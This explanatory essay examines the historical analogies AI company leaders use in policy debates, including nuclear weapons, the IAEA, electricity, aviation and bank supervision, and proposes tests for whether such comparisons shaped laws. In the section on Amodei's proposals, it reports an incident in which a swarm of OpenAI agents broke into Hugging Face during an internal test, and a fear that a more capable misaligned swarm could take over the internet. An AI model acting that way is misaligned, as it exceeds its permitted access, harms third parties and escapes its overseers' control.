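# How AI leaders' historical analogies affect policy and public expectations

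## Historical analogies in AI policy and the terms needed to judge them

A historical analogy in AI policy is a claim that AI resembles a past technology, project or institution closely enough for its history to guide decisions now. The heads of AI companies often make such claims in interviews, on company blogs and before legislators. They compare AI with the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the physics laboratory CERN, electricity and the internet. People who accept one of these comparisons usually also accept an idea of what governments should do about AI, and that idea differs greatly from one comparison to another.

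Two chief executives made analogies about AI, about a day apart, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026. Dario Amodei, head of the AI developer Anthropic, said in an interview that shipping advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that every country should treat AI like electricity or roads and build its own, according to Nvidia's *‘Largest Infrastructure Buildout in Human History’*.

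A government that accepted Amodei's comparison would turn to an export-control office, which decides who may buy a dangerous good, while one that accepted Huang's would turn to something like a ministry of public works, to provide power supply, data centres and models that draw on the national language. The two approaches are compatible up to a point, since the United States could build freely at home and still refuse to sell to China. But they conflict over that refusal, because if AI is like electricity, every country is a legitimate customer.

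### The four parts of an analogy

Comparisons of this kind have four parts, and it helps to know which of them a given quarrel is about.

- The **precedent** is the past case that the speaker points to.
- The **claimed likeness** is the respect in which, according to the speaker, AI resembles it.
- The **implied remedy** is the institution or rule that the analogy makes look like the natural response.
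- The **expectation** is what a listener comes away believing about how fast AI will move, how dangerous it is and who is in charge of it.

Speakers usually name the precedent and leave listeners to infer much of the rest. Neither Amodei nor Huang spelled out the bottom row of this table, so it is a reconstruction.

| | Chips as nuclear weapons (Amodei) | AI as electricity (Huang) |
|---|---|---|
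| Precedent | The supply of finished weapons to a hostile state | A power network that every country builds |
| Claimed likeness | The buyer gains strength that threatens the seller's security | Every company uses it and whole economies rest on it |
| Implied remedy | The government forbids the sale | Countries build capacity, and chip makers sell to them |
| Expectation | A lead that the seller could soon lose; extreme danger; security officials in charge | Years of construction; ordinary industrial hazards; companies in charge, with governments as promoters and customers |

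Critics of the nuclear comparison have mostly disputed the claimed similarity. According to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, nuclear weapons have a binary value: even one crude, old bomb gives a state enormous political weight that a state with none lacks. The article contrasts them with engines, electricity and AI, whose usefulness is a matter of degree. If that is right, one shipment of chips cannot give a state the political weight that one warhead does.

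The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who pressed Huang on exports in April 2026, made a version of the argument that avoids this objection because it does not depend on a threshold. He argued that any additional compute (the chips and processing time used to train and run AI models) lets a rival train a better model or run more copies of it, and that a million automated hackers are worse than a thousand. This is a serious case for export controls, but it relies little on the comparison with nuclear weapons, and Patel conceded that the chips themselves are not weapons. Huang replied that the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory chips and electricity. His reply is weaker than it sounds because, as Patel pointed out, the United States does restrict the technology for making the most advanced memory chips.

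Huang also complained to a Stanford class that people who start reasoning about AI by comparing it to the atomic bomb "can't finish the rest of the thoughts", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Jensen Huang slams 'stupid' analogy comparing GPUs to nuclear weapons*. People who start by comparing AI to electricity could have the same problem.

People who agree on a precedent can also disagree on the policy that should follow from it. In the *Written Statement of Andrew Ng*, submitted to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum, Ng, an AI researcher who also runs a venture fund, compared AI with electricity. He distinguished a technology, such as an electric motor, from its applications, such as a blender or an electric car. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but he argued that horsepower is a poor measure of risk because either motor can power machinery in a laboratory that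 is making a bioweapon. He objected on the same grounds to rules that classify AI models by the amount of computation behind them, including a White House executive order. He wanted legislators to regulate applications such as medical devices and self-driving cars, and to leave the underlying models alone. A commentary in TIME used the same motor analogy to argue against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large AI models.

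Ng's argument depends on which part of the electricity precedent he chooses. He uses the motor, but the electricity supply has a different history. *The ‘Old AI’*, a short study of early electricity regulation, covers standards and rules in the United States and the nationalisation of the sector in Britain. One of its lessons is that accidents can spur regulation. A legislator could accept that AI is like electricity and, following the British example, conclude that the state should own AI.

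The word "nuclear" is used at least as broadly. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), written by three of the company's leaders, proposed "something like an IAEA", an international authority that would inspect and audit the largest AI projects. Chen (2026), in *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, reported that a former safety lead at the company wants regulation modelled on that of nuclear power plants, with "layers of redundancy" and slow planning before each release. These two comparisons and Amodei's support, respectively, an international inspectorate, a domestic safety regulator and a ban on sales. Scholars also apply the analogy to different problems. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that take lessons from the nuclear domain and sorted them under four problems: the early control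 of a new technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions, and domestic safety rules.

The meaning of an analogy also depends on which AI systems the speaker has in mind. OpenAI's leaders reserved the IAEA comparison for superintelligence, meaning future systems far more capable than people in most fields. They said the risks of 2023 systems seemed in line with those of "other Internet technologies", and they wanted no licences or audits below a high threshold of capability. Both analogies appeared in the same short post and supported nearly opposite policies, so a legislator who quotes only the nuclear or only the internet comparison misrepresents the proposal.

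An analogy can fail because its author has the past wrong, even if the comparison is otherwise sound. People who doubt nuclear comparisons often say that AI has had no Hiroshima to frighten governments into agreement. RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* agrees that AI has had no such event, but it calls the usual story about 1945 too simple. In that story, shock convinced world leaders that they had to stop the spread of nuclear weapons.

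Hatz thinks differences between AI and a precedent count against an analogy less than critics suppose. Many of the works in the review use nuclear history without proposing to copy a nuclear institution. They borrow vocabulary such as deterrence, study a failed plan to avoid repeating it, or cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to make bold proposals respectable now. When the lesson is cautionary, the differences can even be the useful part of the analogy. This defence applies better to scholars than to company leaders, who are more often asking for something. If a chief executive wants an inspectorate like the IAEA's, critics can fairly object that inspectors can count uranium more easily than they can track software.

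### Analogy, metaphor and framing

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, the widest survey of such comparisons. He starts from textbook definitions, in which a metaphor is an implied comparison between two unlike things that have something in common, and an analogy is a comparison with "a resulting predictive or explanatory effect". He then uses the two words more or less interchangeably because people seem to process them in similar ways.

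When judging influence on policy, it is better to separate historical analogies from other comparisons. Maas's list includes AI as a black box, an alien, a brain and a "stochastic parrot". These metaphors may well affect what people think, but they have no historical record to check. The Manhattan Project and the IAEA do have records, such as budgets and a founding treaty, so a reader can check whether the precedent worked as the speaker implies and whether a later bill resembles it. Only a few of the 55 items on Maas's list are historical in this sense, including nuclear weapons and a group made up of electricity, fire and the internal combustion engine.

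Framing, the broadest of the three terms, means presenting an issue so that some of its features, causes and solutions stand out over others. Every historical analogy frames AI. In Maas's account, the nuclear comparison draws policymakers' attention to geopolitics, races between states and proliferation, while the electricity comparison draws it to use across many sectors and to effects on capital, labour and inequality. Each comparison obscures the issues that the other highlights. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* also stresses this drawback in its account of Maas's work.

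But framing needs no precedent. Calling AI a "product" frames it in a way that points towards product-safety law, which Maas thinks is a poor fit for risks that arise while a model is still in development. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes two other views of AI, neither based on a past institution, and compares them to the drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit depending on the viewer. People who see AI as an instrument are content with gradual safeguards, liability after the event and rules for each sector. Those who see it as an actor that shapes society in ways no single person controls find the same measures inadequate.

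The distinction affects what counts as evidence. A senator who speaks of a race with China has framed AI as a contest but has not yet compared it to the Apollo program. A survey in which most people call AI dangerous does not show that they are thinking of the atomic bomb.

### The six precedents

- The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime programme in which the United States built the first atomic bombs, and it is the standard example of a crash project, a state-funded effort to reach one technical goal fast.
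- Apollo, another crash project but a civilian and public one, put American astronauts on the Moon in 1969.
- The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and runs safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection for checking that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.
- CERN is a laboratory near Geneva where European states have pooled money since 1954 for particle physics experiments that few of them could afford alone.
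- Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that most of the economy uses and whose gains depend on how widely and how well people adopt it.
- The internet grew from research networks that the US government paid for into a commercial system under fairly light regulation, and Huang cited it at Davos as an earlier "platform shift" of the kind now under way with AI, according to the World Economic Forum (2026).

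### Who counts as an AI leader

"AI leader" here means the heads and senior staff of companies that develop AI models or make the chips for them, and investors who speak for those companies. Amodei, Huang and OpenAI's three authors qualify. Ng qualifies as an investor, though he is also a researcher. The term excludes academics, officials and campaigners, however prominent. *Calls for AI regulation grow as experts warn of dystopian future* (Rao, 2026) quotes a historical analogy from outside the group. In October 2026, one of the so-called godfathers of AI said governments should approach AI like medicine or aviation. Meredith Whittaker, who runs the messaging service Signal, is also outside the group, although she appeared alongside Amodei in Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI’s Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026).

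People who have left a company are harder to classify. The sensible test is the post a person holds when speaking, so the former OpenAI safety lead counts as an outsider. This case is close, because a listener may well notice the company's name but miss the word "former".

AI leaders have a stake in the policies their analogies support. Huang sells the chips that Amodei would keep out of China, and *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that Huang has urged governments to rely on existing laws over new AI regulation. Ng accuses large companies of promoting fear to get licensing rules that keep competitors out. Having an interest does not make a leader's comparison wrong, but it gives legislators a reason to look for what the speaker has left out.

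The other reason is that leaders did not invent most of these analogies. Hatz's review includes work from 2015, eight years before OpenAI's post, on the physicist Leó Szilárd's attempts to keep fission research secret. In the post, OpenAI called nuclear energy "a commonly used historical example". A senator who mentions the IAEA may have got the analogy from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or from a scholar whom Altman had also read.

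### Adoption

Adoption means that a legislator, an official or a member of the public takes up a comparison or the remedy it implies. People can adopt one without the other. A politician can call for a Manhattan Project for AI but vote no money for it. A parliament can also pass strict rules without any such precedent in mind. Hatz notes that the European Union's AI Act took its approach to risk from product-safety law.

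A leader who makes a historical comparison may have had nothing to do with the policy that appears alongside it. When Amodei made his nuclear comparison at Davos, the United States already had a ban on exporting advanced AI chips to China, and President Trump was easing it. The remark cannot have produced the ban, but anyone who saw the two together in 2026 without checking the dates could easily have thought it did.

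Two questions apply to each of the six precedents. What remedy does the analogy imply when the precedent is described accurately? Is there evidence that legislators or the public took the comparison, or the remedy, from AI company leaders?

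## How an analogy could change a policy

A leader's analogy can change a law only if somebody draws a conclusion from it that they would not have drawn otherwise. Psychologists mostly agree on how people draw conclusions from analogies. Political scientists and historians, who have studied how officials do it when they face a decision, disagree more.

### Relations carry over and listeners fill the gaps

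Most later work on analogy builds on *Structure-Mapping* (1983) by the psychologist Dedre Gentner. She calls the familiar case the base and the new case the target. A person who hears an analogy matches the things in the two cases, then applies some statements about the base to the target but leaves out many others.

Her main example is the claim that a hydrogen atom is like the solar system. The sun pairs with the nucleus and a planet with the electron. The sun is yellow, but nobody concludes that the nucleus is yellow, because people drop the attributes of single objects. They keep relations between objects, so the electron revolves around the nucleus. They don't keep every relation, though. The sun is both hotter and more massive than a planet, and only the difference in mass carries over. Mass belongs to a connected system with force, distance and motion: if the planet were the heavier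 body, the sun would go round it. Temperature has no place in that system. Gentner calls the preference for connected relations systematicity, and her three rules look roughly like this:

- A(b) is dropped.
- R(b₁, b₂) becomes R(t₁, t₂).
- R′[R₁(b₁, b₂), R₂(b₃, b₄)] takes priority over isolated relations.

The b's are things in the base, the t's are their counterparts in the target, A is an attribute, R is a relation, and R′ is a relation between relations, such as "causes".

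Suppose a speaker says that the United States needs a Manhattan Project for AI because China is close behind. A listener pairs wartime Germany with China and the bomb with advanced AI. The listener also knows that fear of Germany led the US government to fund and direct a secret project that produced the bomb. Although the speaker mentioned only the rival, the listener can infer that an AI project would also involve public money, government control and secrecy, because the rivalry led to all three in the original story.

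Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, calls these additions candidate inferences. Experiments by Gentner and Catherine Clement support the idea that people prefer predictions that follow from a shared causal system. Candidate inferences are guesses, so a careful person would check that they are consistent with each other, fit what is already known about the target and, if there is a goal, bear on it. A busy legislator may not. Because listeners draw these inferences themselves, a speaker can also lead them to a remedy without asking for it, and can later deny having asked.

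### What officials use analogies for

In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) examined whether leaders reason with historical analogies or only use them to win support for decisions. He studied the American decisions in 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send large numbers of troops to the South, using declassified documents and interviews with senior officials.

He argues that analogies help a decision-maker with six tasks. Three are diagnostic: identifying the kind of situation, judging how much is at stake and suggesting what to do. The other three are evaluating whether an option would work, whether it would be morally right and what could go wrong.

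Three precedents mattered most in the 1965 debate over Vietnam. Munich, where Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia in 1938, mainly suggested that giving way would bring a bigger war. Korea, where American troops had fought from 1950 to 1953 to save the South from a communist invasion, made Vietnam look like one state attacking another. It suggested that the United States should use force and that force would succeed. It also gave reason for caution, because China had entered the Korean War when American troops advanced north. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese communists defeated the French in 1954, suggested that a Western army would lose. George Ball, the under secretary of state, pressed that comparison on his colleagues but failed to persuade them.

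Khong's best argument is that the Korean analogy explains which option officials chose in Vietnam. Anti-communism could explain why President Johnson's government intervened, but it is much worse at explaining why officials chose gradual bombing and a limited ground war when the military had proposed heavier attacks. The Korean precedent explains this restraint, since officials remembered that China had entered that war and wanted to avoid provoking another Chinese intervention. If Khong is right, an analogy can influence the details of a policy even when officials have already settled its general direction. The influence of an AI leader's analogy may therefore appear in a bill's specific provisions as well as its stated purpose.

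The political scientist Richard Neustadt and the historian Ernest May were more interested in preventing mistakes. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, they designed "mini-methods" to slow the "plunge toward action". Officials first list what they know, what is unclear and what they presume. They then write down how the present case resembles the past one and how it differs.

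An essay published by the Rockefeller Foundation applies this advice to AI by contrasting calls for "an FDA for AI" with calls for "an MPAA for AI". The Food and Drug Administration inspects and approves medicines, so the first analogy implies government approval of AI products. The MPAA, the American film studios' association, rates films, so the second implies that the industry regulates itself. According to the essay, both analogies are flawed because AI is neither a distinct industry nor a specific set of products.

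Listing likenesses and differences, as Neustadt and May recommend, would quickly show the limits of comparing AI models to drugs. Both can harm people who cannot judge the danger. But a company seeks approval of a drug for a stated use, whereas people put a general AI model to uses that its developer never tested. Someone who still wanted an FDA for AI would have to say exactly what the agency would approve. The method's weakness is that officials can make the list and then ignore it. Ball wrote a long memorandum in 1964 on how Vietnam differed from Korea, and his colleagues went on reasoning from Korea.

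### Where a comparison enters the process

People other than policymakers also reason by analogy. Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI surveys 55 comparisons for AI and describes five stages at which a comparison can affect what happens to a technology.

1. Inventors and investors use it to decide what to build. Calling electric cars "computers on wheels" reportedly helped keep engineers and money in the field after General Motors cancelled its EV1.
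2. Researchers use it to decide what to study. The likeness between software code and legal text drew legal scholars towards the social effects of code.
3. Campaigners and officials use it to decide what deserves attention. Campaigns that dwelt on gruesome injuries helped to secure bans on blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines, but the same approach has worked less well against "killer robots".
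4. Policymakers use it to decide which problems and remedies are relevant. Early debates on nanotechnology borrowed heavily from asbestos and genetically modified organisms.
5. Legislators and judges use it to fit the technology into existing law.

AI leaders mostly aim their public comparisons at the third and fourth stages, but the evidence is clearer at the fifth. Maas gives an example from internet law. In the mid-2000s, US courts hearing censorship disputes tended to treat search engines like newspaper editorials. This matters because American law protects an editor's choice of what to print. If the judges had compared search engines to telephone companies, which carry everyone's calls, they would have started from a different body of law.

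Maas's other main example is the word "cyberspace". For more than a decade the US military treated the internet as a domain of conflict, like land, sea, air and space. He connects this with a larger military role in computer security and with the creation of US Cyber Command. The connection is plausible, since armed forces organise themselves by domain. But foreign hackers were also breaking into American networks, and the military might have set up a similar command whatever it called the internet.

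The search-engine case is better evidence because judges, unlike legislators voting on a bill, have to publish their reasons. The comparison therefore appears in the reasoning that leads to the result.

### Whether the two cases must be alike

Critics of nuclear comparisons usually say that AI and nuclear weapons are too different. They argue that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is a general-purpose technology, that private companies develop it, that software is hard to detect, that experts disagree about the risks, and that the technology changes quickly. Hatz collected these objections and then asked how scholars use nuclear history.

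Hatz searched two scholarly databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language work, screened the results and followed up their reference lists. The 43 works included were mainly about AI risks or governance, drew explicitly on nuclear history or strategy, engaged properly with a nuclear case and made recommendations.

The four problem areas call on quite different parts of nuclear history:

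| Problem | Nuclear case | Lesson that scholars drew |
|---|---|---|
| Early control of a new technology | Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project | Do not put off safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve a lead |
| Strategy between rivals | Mutual assured destruction | Rivals able to sabotage each other's AI projects might deter a bid for dominance |
| International institutions | Control of uranium and plutonium | Control advanced chips, which are easier to find than software |
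| Domestic safety | Regulation of nuclear power plants | Make developers show that risks stay below a set limit |

Hatz thinks an analogy doesn't have to be close to supply useful concepts, warnings or precedents for bold proposals. The standard warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. One study in the review concludes that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and predicts that AI proposals that freeze one country's lead will look just as unfair to its rivals. One bold proposal is an international monopoly over AI chips. Its supporters can point out that in the 1940s governments seriously discussed giving up national control of atomic energy.

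Under Gentner's theory, a difference between two objects weakens an analogy only if it breaks a relation that the conclusion depends on. The fact that AI is software, while uranium is a metal, is a serious objection to an IAEA for AI because IAEA inspectors rely on being able to measure the material. The same difference does not affect the lesson of the Baruch Plan, which depends on how a rival sees a proposal. So critics are right about many plans to copy a nuclear institution, and Hatz is right that this does not undermine the other uses of the analogy.

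There are two reasons not to rely too heavily on Hatz's conclusion. The selection rules favoured works that found something in nuclear history to recommend, so a short article arguing that the whole comparison was a mistake could easily have been excluded. The review also deals with the analogy's value to researchers, and the 43 works contain little about whether it ever led a minister to change course. A more basic difficulty, which some of them acknowledge, is that nuclear weapons arrived only once, so nobody can see how events would have gone under another policy.

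### Justification and common stock

Officials may instead decide first and look for a historical precedent afterwards. Mumford argues in *Parallels, prescience and the past* that since the start of the War on Terror, policymakers have increasingly chosen analogies to serve an ideology rather than to inform decisions. On this view, a senator who wants to spend money on AI compares it to the Manhattan Project, and one who wants to leave companies alone compares it to the internet. We could then infer the senator's preference from the comparison, but removing it would not change the policy.

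Khong can judge whether analogies shaped the decisions of 1965 or only justified them, because historians have the officials' private papers. Officials used the same analogies among themselves, where they had no public to persuade, and the analogies help explain which option they chose. Nobody has comparable papers for most AI decisions. The record from the past few years is mainly speeches, hearings and press releases, where one would expect analogies to serve as justification.

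The sceptical account is also incomplete, because an analogy that did not change the speaker's mind may still change a listener's. A committee chair who has already chosen a policy may need ten more votes, and a familiar precedent may help to get them. A company leader may likewise pick a comparison for commercial reasons and still convince people who have no commercial interest.

I think the harder problem is that leaders and legislators share the same historical references. They went to similar schools and have seen the same films, and everyone knows roughly what the Manhattan Project was.

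Gentner reports that people are much more likely to recall a past case when it resembles the present one on the surface. In one study, 70 per cent of participants used such a case, and 30 per cent used a case with only a deeper similarity. Two people worried about a powerful technology and a foreign rival could therefore both think of the atomic bomb independently.

A recent argument that analogies influence policy faces this difficulty. Boine's *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* begins with AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champions Lee Sedol in 2016 and Ke Jie in May 2017. China published a national AI plan two months after the second match. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called the defeats China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 alarmed Americans and spurred the US space programme. American writers and officials adopted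 the Cold War language, and Boine argues that it made export controls and investment restrictions seem natural and cooperation seem naive.

Lee's book appeared in 2018, so its Sputnik comparison cannot have prompted a plan from 2017, though the matches themselves might have. The timing is more plausible in the United States, where a national commission on AI used Cold War parallels in 2021 and recommended public investment in chip factories, and Congress voted $52 billion in subsidies the next year. But the commission also had a reason unrelated to Sputnik, which was that the United States depended on chips from Taiwan, 110 miles from mainland China. Boine makes a good case that the Cold War story was widespread, but the evidence that it caused the subsidies is weaker.

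### Five tests of influence

Each of these difficulties suggests something to check before crediting a policy to a leader's analogy.

1. The leader's comparison came first. If officials had drafted the policy before the leader spoke, the comparison can at most have helped to justify it.
2. The wording matches. Two people saying "Manhattan Project" proves little, because the phrase is common stock. An unusual phrase, or the same factual mistake, is much better evidence.
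3. The remedy matches. One precedent can support several remedies, so the match has to extend to details.
4. There was a channel, such as a hearing, a meeting or a letter, through which the comparison could have reached the people who wrote the policy.
5. No rival source explains the policy better. Rivals include scholars, campaigners, older laws and plain events.

Failing the first test normally rules out the claim. Failing the others is less conclusive, because a private conversation may leave no record and a good legislative drafter will rewrite borrowed language.

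In a hypothetical case, the head of an AI company tells a Senate committee in March that the government should investigate serious AI failures as it investigates plane crashes, through a board of experts that looks for causes without punishing anyone. She asks for "a flight recorder in every model" and wants the board's findings kept out of lawsuits. In June, a senator on the committee introduces a bill that creates such a board, requires developers to keep detailed logs and bars litigants from using the findings. In a press release, the senator calls for a flight recorder in every model. A reporter who compared the testimony with the bill might well conclude that the executive had written the bill.

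The committee's files include a staff draft from January that already has the board and the logs, so the executive's testimony cannot have produced them. The more likely source is a think tank that had proposed both the year before, citing the same aviation precedent. The executive probably did supply the phrase about flight recorders and the clause on lawsuits. The draft contains neither, and the think tank wanted courts to be free to use the findings. She had testified in front of the senator, and her company's lawyers sent the committee suggested text a week later.

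Even then, the analogy may have had little influence on the clause, because the lawyers could have asked for it without mentioning aeroplanes. The staff's memoranda might settle the point. If the staff argued in them that pilots and airlines speak more freely when findings stay out of court, and that AI developers would do the same, they were reasoning from the precedent. If they recorded only that the company was worried about being sued, ordinary lobbying is the better explanation.

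## The comparisons AI leaders have made and what they asked for

The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for outsiders to check AI companies' work, but they based their proposals on different institutions. In May 2023, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues proposed an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that independent evaluators work inside every company that builds frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time. He cited banking as a precedent, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's own employees.

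The table lists these and other occasions on which a leader joined a comparison to a request.

| Date | Speaker and audience | Precedent | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman, to a US Senate hearing | The IAEA | A similar agency for AI |
| 22 May 2023 | Altman and two colleagues, on OpenAI's website | The IAEA | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment for the largest projects |
| Late 2023 | Ng, to the US Senate's AI Insight Forum | Electric motors | Rules for applications, and none that depend on a model's compute |
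| January 2026 | Huang, at Davos | Electricity and roads | Every country builds its own AI |
| January 2026 | Amodei, to a Bloomberg interviewer at Davos | Selling nuclear weapons to North Korea | No advanced chips for China |
| June 2026 | Amodei, on his own website | Aircraft | Compulsory tests, with unsafe models kept off the market |
| September 2026 | Amodei, on his own website | Bank supervisors | Evaluators with lasting access inside each company |
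| 23 September 2026 | Altman, to the UN Security Council | The Renaissance and the Industrial Revolution | Common standards and fast reporting of incidents |

The table's eight rows come from only four people. It has no rows for others who are at least as prominent, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk, Eric Schmidt and the investor Marc Andreessen. People who select quotations also prefer striking ones. The table can therefore show who said what and when, which the tests of influence require, but it cannot show which comparison is most common in the industry. That would require counting the comparisons in a fixed set of speeches and posts, whether or not they are striking.

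### OpenAI's inspectorate

Altman's company called for an agency like the IAEA at the Senate hearing, before it published its post on superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*. The post is the better guide to what Altman wanted because it sets out what the agency would do.

The three authors made a narrow comparison. In a passage quoted in *Linkpost governance of superintelligence by OpenAI*, they wrote that people cannot simply react to events when a technology might threaten humanity's existence, and they gave nuclear energy and synthetic biology as examples. Synthetic biology has no equivalent of the IAEA, so the comparison alone does not show that AI needs an inspectorate, and the authors needed further reasons to prefer the nuclear model.

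Their reasons were mostly practical. The authority would cover any project above a threshold of capability or of resources such as compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether projects met safety standards, and restrict deployment where necessary. They hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make this workable. They also suggested that companies begin by voluntarily adopting parts of what the authority might one day require, and that individual countries follow.

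That order matters when judging whether a government took OpenAI's advice. A government that collected voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023 would have matched the first step of the plan, even if no official had mentioned the IAEA. But it might equally have collected them because it had no law ready, as governments often do.

The post also proposed two ways to manage the pace of development, which AI Business' *OpenAI Founders Warn AI ‘Superintelligence’ is Like Nuclear Power* describes. Major governments could set up a joint project that existing AI efforts would join, or developers could agree to limit how much the most advanced systems improve each year. The joint project sounds like CERN if scientists run it, or the Manhattan Project if the military does, but OpenAI's leaders used neither name. The yearly limit had no obvious precedent.

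### Amodei's aircraft and banks

In his June 2026 policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that frontier models should go through technical testing and auditing, as aeroplanes do. He wanted any model that fell short of high safety standards to be kept off the market or withdrawn from it.

Aviation regulators are best known for deciding whether a finished aircraft may carry passengers. By September, Amodei was worried about what AI systems might do before release. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development by helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Amodei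 thought that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

A test before release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face attack. This probably helps explain why Amodei chose banking as his comparison, since a supervisor on a bank's premises can watch its conduct as it happens. He wanted evaluators to have the same access as employees, report incidents, and examine both how companies train models and the resulting models.

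Bank supervision is a stronger arrangement than the first step Amodei based on it. Bank supervisors work for a regulator with legal powers, and a bank cannot refuse them. Amodei's evaluators would come from third parties such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and Anthropic was letting them in voluntarily. He did ask governments to require the same of other frontier companies. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) included embedded evaluators among five elements of a proposed law. This would bring the arrangement closer to bank supervision. By then Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators.

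The other four elements were compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and rules for pacing the frontier more generally. Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm they had. He said a halt would be infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

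Much of what Amodei proposes in his September essay resembles OpenAI's 2023 plan, and the requests changed less over those three years than the historical precedents did. His essay also begins with a voluntary step by a company, then moves to coordination within democratic countries, and ends with an attempt at global coordination. His speed limit has the same general purpose as OpenAI's yearly limit on improvement, but it targets AI systems that build their successors.

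That would fit the sceptical view that people choose a remedy first and look for a precedent afterwards. But the two plans came from different companies, so they could also be alike because people who worry about advanced AI share ideas. The slogan in Amodei's title came from an earlier open letter, also called "pacing the frontier", which AI company employees had signed in July. His essay links the phrase to the letter's site. A legislator who talks about pacing the frontier may therefore have got the phrase from the employees rather than from Amodei.

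"Embedded evaluators" with "employee-like access" is a better phrase to look for in later bills because it is unusual and describes a specific arrangement. A bill that used those words and gave the evaluators the same access to training processes would do well on the tests for matching wording and matching remedy.

### The same speaker before different audiences

OpenAI made the IAEA comparison to senators and to the general public in the same month, so the audience made little difference in 2023. Altman made a different kind of comparison to the UN Security Council in September 2026, saying AI could bring "a new renaissance of creativity and discovery" or repeat the disruption and disorder of the Industrial Revolution, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

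Neither precedent is an institution, so a government cannot copy a renaissance the way it could copy the IAEA's inspections or reporting rules. Altman's contrast sets expectations but does not specify a remedy.

He made his requests separately from the historical comparison, and they would make equal sense without it. Stanciuc reported that he asked for common standards for testing what models can do, assessing their risks and keeping people in charge, so that countries could compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, technical experts and infrastructure operators.

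The day before, President Trump had used the Industrial Revolution for the opposite purpose. In his own address to the UN, he rejected global regulation of AI and said he would not "stifle growth" of something that was going to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Historians could find plenty of evidence for both the upheaval Altman had in mind and the growth Trump did, so the precedent is a poor guide to what either man wanted from the meeting.

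Amodei has used a wider range of precedents, but his choice seems to depend more on the subject than on the audience. He compares AI with nuclear weapons when discussing what China should not have, and with aircraft and banking when discussing how governments should treat companies like his own. A government that accepted all three comparisons would deny AI chips to a rival and license the industry at home. That policy is consistent, although it treats the same technology as a weapon in one case and a commercial product in the other.

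He has also made an argument about chips that does not rely on the comparison to nuclear weapons. In an essay later in January 2026, he wrote that China was several years behind the United States in making frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years. He saw no reason to give China's AI industry "a giant boost" during that time (SiliconANGLE, 2026). A legislator can check this argument more easily than the remark about North Korea, because it depends on estimates of how far behind China's chip makers are and how soon very powerful AI will arrive. If either estimate is badly wrong, the case for a ban weakens.

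Amodei's long essays often begin with fiction. Amodei (2026) opens *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January essay, with a scene from the film of Carl Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their "technological adolescence". His June essay opens with Treebeard, the slow-moving tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, who stands for political institutions that cannot keep up with AI. In the January essay, Amodei also complained that some of the least sensible voices of 2023 and 2024 had warned about AI in language that recalled religion or science fiction. His own images are gentler, but the comparison with aliens cannot be checked against a historical record.

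Huang has been the most consistent of the four, taking much the same position with business leaders at Davos, Patel's podcast listeners and students at Stanford. It is also the easiest position for him to hold, since Nvidia wants to sell chips to all the countries he encourages to build.

### From 2023 to 2026

In 2023, the precedents in the table were an international inspectorate and the electric motor. In 2026, they included two industries that national regulators already supervise closely. The table has no entries for 2024 or 2025, so it doesn't show when the change happened, and part of the change is due to different people speaking. Only Altman appears in both years, and he switched from the IAEA to the Renaissance, but the evidence for his switch is a handful of statements.

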